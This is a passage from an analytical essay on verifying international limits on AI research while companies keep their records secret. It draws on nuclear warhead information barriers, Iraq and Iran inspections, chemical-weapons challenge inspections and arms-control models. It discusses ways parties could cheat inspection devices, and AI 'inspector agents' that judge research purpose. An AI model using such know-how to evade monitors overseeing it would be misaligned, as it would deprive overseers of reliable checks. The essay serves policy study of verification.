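If a flag brings no penalty, a cheater can call it a false alarm, as the innocent companies do. In the illustrative example, about 49 of the 58 flags are false alarms. The system overview calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch could come from deliberate evasion, a random hardware error or software that misjudged an unusual case, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. The overview warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, and it cites the overconfident assessments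 of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example of the danger.

Aumann and Lindell's definition rules out this excuse by requiring a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning it has only a negligible chance of accusing an honest party. In one of their protocols, a party sends two encrypted versions of a program, and the other party opens one at random to check it. A cheat who alters one version has a 50% chance of exposure, and an honest party always passes. With ten versions, the chance of exposure rises to 90%. There is no comparable test for the purpose of research, because an honest safety project can look exactly like a prohibited one.

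The paper's basic definition may count stopping halfway as cheating, because an honest party can save its progress and restart after a crash. An agreement could adopt a similar rule. If a company's enclave failed just before releasing a verdict, the company would have to rerun the same query on the same committed record.

In the original protocols, a victim who catches the other party cheating can't convince anyone else, since the victim could have invented the evidence. Asharov and Orlandi's version gives the victim a certificate that anyone can check, so a private complaint can become a public finding. Nobody can forge a certificate against an honest party, and publishing one doesn't reveal the victim's secrets.

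A signed verdict from an enclave would resemble such a certificate, but it would prove only that the agreed model had answered "prohibited". Other governments could verify the signature, but they could not tell from it whether the verdict was one of the 9 correct flags or one of the 49 false ones. To find out, someone would have to examine other evidence, much of it in the record that the company wants to keep secret.

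## What weapons inspectors did when the evidence was secret

Weapons inspectors have worked with secret evidence for decades, and their success has depended heavily on what they were trying to find out. Engineers have built devices that test whether a closed container holds a real nuclear warhead and display only a pass or fail, which keeps the warhead's design hidden. Inspectors who wanted to know the purpose of a factory in Iraq or a set of experiments in Iran spent years comparing documents, purchases and interviews, and some of their conclusions remained uncertain.

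### A pass or fail from a secret measurement

For most of the nuclear age, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles and bombers, which are large and easy to count. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). A treaty on dismantling warheads would need a closer check, because a state could hand over dummies and keep the real weapons.

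Radiation can expose a dummy. The materials in a warhead emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, but a detailed measurement could also reveal the design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only the result. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe one such device, TRIS, which they built at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It works as follows:

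1. The host puts a warhead or component that both sides accept as genuine in front of the detector. TRIS sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy groups, subtracts the background radiation and stores the 17 results as a digitally signed template.
2. The host later presents another item of the same declared type, and TRIS measures it in the same way.
3. TRIS calculates how far the two sets of numbers differ, using a standard measure called the reduced chi-square:

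χ² = (1 ÷ ν) × Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)² ÷ σᵢ²

Here mᵢ is the new item's result in energy group i, tᵢ is the template's, and σᵢ is the expected uncertainty in the difference. The divisor ν is roughly the number of groups. TRIS confirms the item if the value is below 4, which means the two measurements typically differ by less than twice the expected uncertainty.

A steel plate divides the processor into a classified side and an unclassified side. Once the measurements begin, the two sides exchange only whole-number codes, sent as light through pinholes in the plate. Each code makes a small screen display a fixed message.

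The host supplies the equipment, because Seager and colleagues rank protecting the design above convincing the inspector. The inspector must therefore check a machine that the other side built. TRIS hashes its own software with a key that the inspector enters, and the result must match the hash from an identical processor running software known to be correct. A scanner also examines the steel case for holes and checks its weld pattern, which is unique to each case.

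CIVET, a system that Brookhaven National Laboratory developed in the early 1990s, splits control between the host and the inspectors. The host controls the memory card that holds the template (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001, *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*). The inspectors supply a card with check codes for every instruction in the agreed program, and the processor stops if an instruction fails its check.

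The same paper includes a Russian team's analysis of how either side could cheat such a system. The host might hide a radiation source behind a wall, swap the object, or alter the software so that it gives a false pass when it detects a radioactive label. An inspector might disguise a memory chip as an ordinary electrical part and take the measurement home.

Inspectors who use an information barrier must therefore trust the machine instead of the warhead, and secure enclaves pose the same problem. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note that the chips in a digital barrier may contain millions of components too small for X-rays to resolve. They instead built a barrier from about 500 large electrical parts, only 15 of which handle the raw signal. It distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, but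 they leave open how to check the detector, the cables and the origin of the parts.

### Comparing a warhead with a trusted reference

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that never records the secret. The host shines neutrons through an item onto an array of detectors, where the neutrons leave bubbles. An ordinary image made this way would reveal the design, so the host first loads the detectors with the negative of the expected image.

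Suppose a genuine warhead would let 3,000 neutrons reach a particular detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 2,000 counts, so that the total will be 5,000, the figure Glaser (2015) used in his simulations. It preloads every other detector to reach the same total. If the item is genuine, the inspector sees about 5,000 counts on every detector, give or take about 70 from chance, and learns nothing about the design. If the item is a dummy that lets 3,600 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector shows 5,600.

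A cheating host could preload the detectors to match the dummy. To prevent this, the host must prepare two detector arrays, and the inspector decides at the last moment which to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under test. If the items differ, the inspector has at least an even chance of pairing them with the wrong arrays. After five rounds, the host has about a 3% chance of escaping detection. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) showed experimentally that the technique could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

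A Sandia panel that reviewed the 2014 proposal liked the inspector's late choice but found two serious problems. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) explain in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that a failed test can reveal part of the preload, and so part of the design, even when an honest host has only placed a real warhead slightly out of line. The test also proves only that the items are the same, so they could all be empty containers if the host has no trustworthy reference warhead.

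Inspectors need some way other than the measurement itself to establish that the reference warhead is genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests that they make an unannounced visit to a missile base, pick a weapon at random and keep it under joint guard. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with dummies. It might still have planted a few for the inspectors to find, so Marleau and colleagues suggest comparing several randomly chosen warheads.

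Inspectors can instead check agreed attributes, such as whether an item contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. This needs no reference item, but it is easier to fool. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which forms of cheating will pass.

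A yes-or-no answer is enough in these cases because the property is physically present when the inspector measures it. The parties can agree beforehand on what counts as a match, and they can establish the reference by other means. The owner's plans for the warhead do not affect the result.

AI research has no equivalent reference for judging purpose. A template of a known prohibited method would match all three versions of the running case, and a complete record of one proven violation might look nothing like the record of another.

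References could help with narrower questions, such as whether the model a company submitted for testing was the one its customers used. A verifier could take the reference from randomly chosen customer requests, since the company depends on serving its customers much as a state depends on its missiles.

Even for warheads, these devices have remained experimental. Researchers have demonstrated CIVET on real warheads and components, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a new version of TRIS. But *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

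### Al Hakam

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. One of the sites it inspected was Al Hakam, a plant south-west of Baghdad with large fermentation tanks. Iraq said the plant made protein for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops, as the Middle East Policy Council recounts, but the same tanks could also grow anthrax.

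Visiting the plant did not settle what it was for. In 1991 the inspectors noted that some of Iraq's biological sites could serve civilian or military purposes, but they found no conclusive evidence of weapons work. According to a former UNSCOM official cited in CBW Events, the internal report of a later inspection concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to produce biological weapons. The report infuriated some of the inspectors who had taken part.

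In autumn 1994, UNSCOM changed its approach and added up the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired, then tried to account for all of it, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the Iraq war. Growth media are nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had bought far more growth media than its claimed medical use required, and *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* reports that Iraq tried to hide this with forged documents. This evidence, along with inspections and interviews, convinced UNSCOM that Iraq's declarations were fundamentally wrong.

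Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive programme. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and it handed over many more documents. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq disclosed in January 1996 that it had intended Al Hakam to be a specialised plant for filling biological munitions.

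Iraq did make insecticide at Al Hakam. Several sources later told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that it did so to provide cover for the equipment. A company could similarly run a real safety project to explain experiments it wanted for another reason.

Iraq had little right to keep secrets from UNSCOM. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors access to sites, staff and records, although Iraq often obstructed them. UNSCOM reported its findings to the Security Council, where at least two members had begun to press for an end to trade sanctions. The growth media evidence persuaded those members that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

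The eventual finding about purpose was close to certain because Iraq's own admissions and documents supported it, but the amounts remained uncertain. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a US Senate report, quotes an intelligence estimate stating that Iraq admitted making 30,000 litres of concentrated agents. UNSCOM thought the true output of anthrax and botulinum toxin could have been two to four times what Iraq claimed.

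Partly because of that unresolved gap, intelligence agencies later wrongly believed that Iraq still had biological weapons in 2003. The missing material, together with excessive purchases and a forged explanation, was strong evidence of a past programme but much weaker evidence of what Iraq possessed years later.

Verifiers of AI research could look for similar mismatches in purchases of computing time or data, using suppliers' records that the inspected party doesn't control. This would work best for large projects, since purchases for the 40 small experiments would hardly stand out.

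### Iran's past weapons work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had a similar question about Iran. It wanted to know whether earlier work on detonators, explosives and computer models had been part of an effort to design a nuclear weapon.

In 2005 a member state gave the IAEA documents that appeared to come from inside an Iranian weapons project, and more than ten states eventually supplied information. Iran called the documents forgeries. The agency compared them with purchase records, satellite images and scientific publications. It also interviewed a member of a nuclear smuggling network and a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran.

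In 2015, alongside the wider nuclear deal, Iran agreed to a timetable for resolving the remaining questions. It sent written explanations, met IAEA experts and allowed a visit to Parchin, a military site. Iranian technicians took the samples there under an arrangement that the agency kept confidential.

In December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

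Its findings on individual pieces of evidence were more cautious. The detonators had features relevant to a nuclear weapon, but the IAEA acknowledged that such detonators had growing civilian and conventional military uses. At Parchin, the evidence did not support Iran's claim that a building had stored chemicals, but the IAEA said Iran's extensive changes to the site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

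Inspectors therefore inferred the purpose largely from how the pieces of evidence fitted together. An inspector with only the detonator records could not have reached that conclusion, and a model inspector that saw only one team's files would have the same difficulty.

The IAEA's governing board and the public could read the assessment, but much of the underlying intelligence stayed secret. Iran had complained for years that it could see only some of the documents against it. The IAEA didn't have all the evidence either. In 2018 Israel announced that it had taken a large archive of Iranian weapons documents from a Tehran warehouse, so a much fuller record had existed when the IAEA wrote its report.

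### Managed access and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for inspecting a site that may hold legitimate secrets. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

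During the inspection, the host may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present, which is close to a one-bit query. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

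Managed access is less suitable for AI research because most of the evidence in an AI company is on the computers. At a chemical plant, inspectors can often leave the computers covered because they may learn what they need from a sample taken from a pipe or drain.

The timetable would also need to change. The host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before giving them access to the site. That is long enough to rewrite many research notes, though commitments made during the work would expose changes to the original files.

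No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to use such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. But automatic triggers would also send inspectors to companies whose unusual activity was innocent, and each visit would put secrets at risk.

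International bodies may be better placed than rival governments to handle accusations. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 in *Who Watches?* (2026). International bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that provided for challenge verification. These figures count treaty provisions, so they don't show how often anyone used them.

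### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing body of inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare certain facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The draft included managed access to protect confidential information.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would do little to expose a determined cheat but would still endanger confidential business information and the country's defensive research. American drug companies had worried that visitors could learn valuable details of their production methods, such as the strains and growing conditions they used.

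Commercial secrecy was an important objection, but not the only cause of the failure. An article in War on the Rocks also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls. The United States complained that the inspections were too weak to catch violators and also intrusive enough to expose secrets, although these objections usually support opposite changes.

### Where AI research falls

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a partial explanation for why some technologies are so hard to control. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors need more access, and if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

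Their study of 24 technologies produced this pattern:

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
| **Prohibited use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

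The War on the Rocks article places biotechnology in the most difficult group. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Inspectors could overcome this difficulty in the rare case of Al Hakam because they had unusual powers over a defeated country.

The same article puts large AI computing clusters somewhere in the middle. They use a lot of power and depend on a few chip suppliers, so they are relatively easy to find. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the military.

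AI research is closer to biotechnology, and perhaps even harder to inspect. To tell versions A and B of the running case apart, an inspector would have to read the general-model team's files, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe treat technology as only one influence on whether states cooperate, so AI's place in the bottom-right group doesn't prove that an agreement is impossible.

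AI research differs from older weapons programmes in important ways. Its verifiers may have agents' logs, while the inspectors in Iraq had to reconstruct a programme from invoices, interviews and forged papers. But a company can copy a training method for free without leaving a gap in any inventory, while growth media are bulky and someone has to sell them.

Inspectors of AI research would also find it harder to keep up with the science. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. An agreement that relied on expert judgement would have to recruit from the same small group of engineers.

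Past investigations were slow, which may be the greatest difficulty. UNSCOM needed four years to obtain Iraq's admission, and the IAEA published its assessment of Iran 12 years after most of the work had ended. If a cheating rival could catch up within months, a finding that took four years would come too late to prevent the harm.

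## Whether secrecy forces a choice between weak verification and disclosure

A confidentiality-preserving query keeps from the verifier the kind of material on which UNSCOM and the IAEA based their findings about purpose, which seems to leave it with a bad choice. The argument below is a reconstruction, assembled from worries that different authors raise separately:

1. Whether research was prohibited depends on its purpose, and the evidence of purpose lies in the code, the prompts and their context.
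2. A confidentiality-preserving query gives the verifier only an agreed answer.
3. A verifier may find a state in breach only on grounds that it can examine.
4. So the verifier must either settle for a weak finding or obtain the grounds, which means disclosure.

Negotiators could avoid the problem by writing a rule that doesn't depend on purpose. If they keep a purpose-based rule, the conclusion depends on how one reads steps 2 and 3.

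### Transparency against security

Political scientists have studied a more general form of this conflict. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to spend less could leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could let the other side's inspectors go wherever they liked. But those inspectors would also learn things that could help their own side in a war or an arms race.

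In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches it. Let k be the cost of an attempt, λ the chance that it succeeds in a given period, G the gain from success, and S the most that the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. Monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and a successful one soon becomes obvious. If future rewards count almost as much as present ones, a deal can hold when

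(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The faster a cheat can succeed, the more closely the other side has to monitor it. Suppose that G is 100, S is 20 and k is 2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, monitoring must catch at least a third of the unsuccessful attempts. If the chance doubles to 20%, monitoring must catch 87.5% of them.

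Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing useful except whether a state was complying, the two requirements would not conflict, and some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

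This result explains much of the appeal of confidentiality-preserving queries. Harack, Trager and colleagues make the same point about AI in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They suggest that a mechanism that could demonstrate compliance without revealing anything else might face no trade-off.

The conflict is worse when inspectors are likely to see other secrets while examining the evidence they need. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors can check production at a few large plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check for weapons work. In AI research, the evidence and the secret may be in the same file. A memo explaining why the general-model team wants a new training method probably also describes the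 method.

### Separating the answer from the secret

In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) addresses this conflict with a design requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should make the compliance claim technically and institutionally separable from everything else the monitors could learn. The inspected party should also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

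Arms control offers at least one example of avoiding this choice. During the talks on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself because they would expose its secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials later devised a sensor for a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

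Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Monitors would check a number, which is much simpler than judging a purpose. Even so, he says it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring could meet his requirement against a state. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption and hiring data, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he doesn't think it settles the question for a whole agreement.

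He also expects the conflict to reinforce itself. A state that fears espionage releases less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics of the agreement in the other state then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the first state's fear of espionage. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that detects more violations can also infer more secrets.

A verdict about purpose adds a difficulty that Daley's test case doesn't have. A query about the 40 training runs could release the word "prohibited" without revealing the training method, but it is much harder to give the reasons for that answer without revealing the method. If the reason is that the general-model team adopted the method for its next system, anyone who wants to check this has to look at that team's plans and code.

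### A judge who has read everything

The verifier receives only a one-word answer, but whoever chose it may have read the entire record, so it isn't necessarily a guess. An AI model acting as inspector in a sealed environment would work this way, and a person could too.

Harack and colleagues describe how human assessors might judge confidential files without releasing them. The two sides would set up a data centre in a neutral location and jointly monitor its hardware, staff and physical security. Automated checks would run there on the inspected party's files. If those checks left doubt, human assessors could read specific parts that the inspected party approved. They would send out one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag visible from outside the building. Harack and colleagues call this the trusted-third-party equivalent of a zero-knowledge proof.

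Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in secure rooms, which sets some precedent for letting outsiders read secret code under tight control. But assessors can't be made to forget what they read. Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. In an extreme case, assessors might live and work in isolation for years, which they consider unworkable in most situations but possibly worth keeping in reserve to save an important agreement.

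The verifier would probably prefer a human judge, who can notice something that nobody thought to test for. The inspected party has more reason to trust a machine, because both sides can inspect its program beforehand and erase its memory afterwards.

Coe and Vaynman consider a similar arrangement in which a third party gets full access and reports only whether a state is complying. They write that this removes the conflict between transparency and security in principle. In practice, each state has to believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side hasn't infiltrated it. They give the example of UNSCOM, which the United States reportedly used to gather intelligence in Iraq.

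So the second step of the argument is true, but it limits only what the verifier sees. The quality of the finding depends on the judge, and the verifier now needs a reason to trust that judge.

### Relying on an instrument without seeing inside it

People often rely on judgements they can't inspect. A doctor may act on a blood test without understanding its chemistry, because others have tried it on patients whose condition they already knew. Treaty inspectors could accept a pass from TRIS in the same way, without seeing the warhead's radiation spectrum.

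The third step therefore needs rewording. A verifier needs grounds it can examine, but those grounds could be evidence that the instrument is reliable. For example, two states could publish a model inspector's error rates on test records and agree to accept its verdicts within those limits. The verifier could then examine the grounds for a finding without reading the record in question.

This is a good answer for a blood test, which checks for the same few diseases each time. But the methods that matter most to an agreement on AI research are ones nobody has seen before, which can't be in the test set. An inspector that did well on variations of known training methods might miss the importance of a new one.

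The problem may be smaller for purpose than for technique, because signs of purpose, such as a changed instruction or a handover to another team, could look much the same whether the method is old or new. Testers could check this by leaving a whole family of methods out of the inspector's development, then testing the inspector on projects that used those methods. If its accuracy fell sharply, its score on familiar methods would be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, which matter most.

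A verdict that comes without reasons is also easy for a guilty state to deny, and it gives an innocent state no specific claim to rebut. In Rowstron's design, however, the inspected party can read the auditor's log, so an innocent state could release the few pages that clear it.

Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusing to release information a breach in itself. But the presumption can be wrong. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no banned weapons left, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. An AI company could likewise refuse just because it wants to protect a valuable algorithm.

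A verdict may also have to persuade governments that took no part in testing the inspector. UNSCOM's evidence about growth media changed minds on the Security Council because the members could follow the reasoning. Governments given only a signed verdict of "prohibited" would have to trust an instrument that two rival powers had built, while those powers disagreed about the result.

Disclosure can also hurt the accuser. Coe and Vaynman describe a disclosure dilemma in which a state that reveals evidence of cheating may weaken other states' reasons to comply, or lose its own ability to detect future cheating. States with secret intelligence have always had this problem, so sealed queries didn't create it.

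Daley's proposals would help a little with third states. He suggests that a security-cleared panel, or one that both sides trust, should test monitoring systems and publish its conclusions with uncertainty ranges, while keeping the methods secret. Other governments could then learn, before any accusation arose, how often a system had been wrong in tests, though the results wouldn't show whether it was wrong in a particular case. Daley says cryptography can't decide who should adjudicate ambiguous evidence.

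### Clearing a state and convicting it

The argument is about finding a breach, which means concluding that a particular piece of research broke the rules. Most verification aims instead at reassurance that a state probably kept them.

A short answer is better suited to clearing a party than to accusing one. When an inspector reports that it found nothing, nobody has been accused, so nobody needs the reasons to prepare a defence. The inspected party also wants to be cleared, so if doubt remains it may volunteer more evidence and can choose the least sensitive way to provide it. In version A of the running case, for example, the company might show that it did leave the hazardous documents out of its next large model.

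Clearing also has no natural standard of proof, so a finding that one government calls weak may be enough for another. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

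The main obstacle to clearing a state of prohibited research is that evidence may be missing from the record. Harack and colleagues explain that it is usually easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. A state can give a credible account of what one research team did, but it would struggle to prove that no other team did prohibited work, even if it published the first team's full record. They recommend starting from what states declare, searching for omissions and accounting for chips. Secrecy doesn't cause this difficulty, so it only partly forces a choice between weak verification and disclosure.

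Convicting a state differs in both respects. It can take much less evidence, since a single memo might show that a company started the 40 runs to build a stronger general-purpose model. But the accused will contest the finding, and other governments will want to know what evidence supports it. The reconstructed argument is strong here, because a sealed verdict might persuade the verifier, especially if the verifier already had other evidence, without being enough to support a public accusation.

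False alarms add to the difference, since a second look harms an innocent state far less than punishment does. Coe and Vaynman's basic model has no false alarms. They note that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises.

Even a conviction need not require full disclosure. The company could black out the memo's description of the method and leave the sentence about its intended use. Baker and colleagues point out that a disclosure can fall anywhere between the single bit of a yes-or-no answer and the terabytes that a large model's weights or a full dataset might occupy. A few kilobytes would often be enough to explain a finding, but they could also be enough to leak an algorithm.

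### Whether full disclosure would settle the purpose

The argument assumes that a verifier with the whole record could reach a strong finding. In version C it couldn't, because the decision to reuse the method comes only after the project has closed.

Experts can also interpret the same evidence differently. METR had access to the agents' reasoning but still called its findings on the Hugging Face attackers' motives tentative.

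Disagreement of this kind limits how accurate any judge can be shown to be. Suppose two expert panels read the complete records of 100 projects and disagree about 20 of them. If each project is either permitted or prohibited, one panel must be wrong in each of those 20 cases, so the panels' average accuracy can't exceed 90%. It would be lower if both panels were also wrong about some of the other 80.

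States could use such panels to measure how much secrecy weakens verification. They could give a model inspector the same test records and compare its verdicts with those of both panels. If its verdicts matched each panel's about as often as the panels' verdicts matched each other, then a government that used the inspector instead of a panel would probably lose little accuracy. The government would still lose the ability to question the reasoning, ask for a missing file or interview the people involved.

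Rival governments may have reasons to disagree whatever the evidence shows. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of a long dispute over whether a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. In their technical arguments, opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters emphasised how hard cheating would be. Experts from rival powers could argue in the same way over whether a safety team's interest in general capabilities was incidental or the real reason for its work.

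A state that opened its records could therefore lose its secrets and remain under suspicion. This weakens the case for demanding disclosure, but it doesn't justify relying on a confidential query that returns only a one-word verdict, because such an answer is poorly suited to a question on which well-informed experts disagree.

### Where the main authors stand

Authors who are optimistic about confidential verification mostly have other kinds of rules in mind. One example is *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the field's success. Amodo wants the parties to define narrow claims that outsiders can check, such as whether chips are only running finished models, which model a company is using for its internal research, or whether training follows agreed code and data. It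 would combine these checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

| Source | What it wants to verify | How far it thinks confidential checks can go |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computation in data centres | Probably workable within a few years of serious effort, though it is unclear whether even most governance questions suit zero-knowledge proofs |
| Baker and colleagues | Measurable properties of models, data and code in projects that use thousands of chips for months | States could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification if they solve the remaining technical problems |
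| Scher | That nobody is doing prohibited research | Automated review suits declared organisations best, but most realistic definitions would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips do |
| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | Any rule that software can check against records of AI workloads | Judgements about meaning need inspector agents and an agreed procedure for ambiguous results |
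| Daley | Advance declaration of training runs above a compute threshold | Separating compliance from secrets is unproven against a state |
| Amodo | Narrow claims about chips, models, code and data | Possible, with several methods in combination |

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues claim only that if negotiators can state a rule in terms of measurable properties, the methods in their paper should allow a verifier to check it. The report by Harack and colleagues doesn't examine specific regulatory rules in depth. Scher is one of its many authors, but the report states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. None of this work supports verdicts about purpose, and Daley's doubts about compute monitoring don't prove that such verdicts are impossible.

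The system overview, which comes closest to the question, gives the intended purpose of a workload as an example of something that can be hard to define in a program, and it leaves such judgements to inspector agents. It asks for a sufficient chance of detection and a low rate of false alarms, not zero leakage or perfect accuracy. When a check fails, it proposes that the parties follow an agreed procedure of increasing disclosure that ends by attributing the failure to either technical error or malice. An inquiry into purpose could have a third outcome, in which both sides accept every fact in the record but still disagree about what the research was for.

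## Changing the rule or disclosing in stages

Negotiators could avoid disputes about purpose by basing the rule on something a query can check. Or they could keep the purpose rule and let the verifier see more of the record, a little at a time, while doubt remains.

If the rule is meant to stop only work on stronger general-purpose models, it should allow version A of the running case, in which a company wants to remove hazardous knowledge. It should stop version B, which aims at a stronger model, and version C once the general-model team adopts the safety team's method.

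### A budget for experiments

An agreement could limit the operations a company may use for experiments, for example to 10^21 a month, as Barnett suggests. A query can check such a total easily, but the 40 runs take only 8 × 10^20 operations, so each of the three versions fits within one month's limit. Barnett estimates that the published experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations, so a laboratory could repeat them 25 times a month. Lowering the limit to 10^20 would spread the 40 runs over eight months, but it would delay A as much as B.

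Barnett also considers limiting the chips a company may use, which would restrict some research that a limit on operations would miss. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop, but its developers used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. He still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations he studied. He suggests that a company's budget could be renewed after an audit showed that it had not used its operations for prohibited activities, but that audit would again require deciding what counts as prohibited.

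A cap would also have to keep falling. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years at the fastest rate, a capability that once took 10^24 operations would take under 3 × 10^20, fewer than the 40 small experiments use. An effective research ban would slow this decline, so a cap depends on such a ban and can't replace it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress.

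### Lists of approved models and banned methods

Scher suggests restricting monitored chips to approved models, so that no model capable of prohibited research can run on them. A query could compare the hash of the model in use with the hashes of the approved models. The parties would still have to decide which models to approve, but they could do that once for each model, with much fuller access than they would have to a rival's research records.

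Scher doubts that anyone can yet make this decision reliably. Developers can filter a model's training data, remove skills afterwards, train the model to refuse certain work or test what it can do, but all these methods have serious weaknesses. He compares the restriction on chips to the software locks that media companies put on films and music, which have a poor track record.

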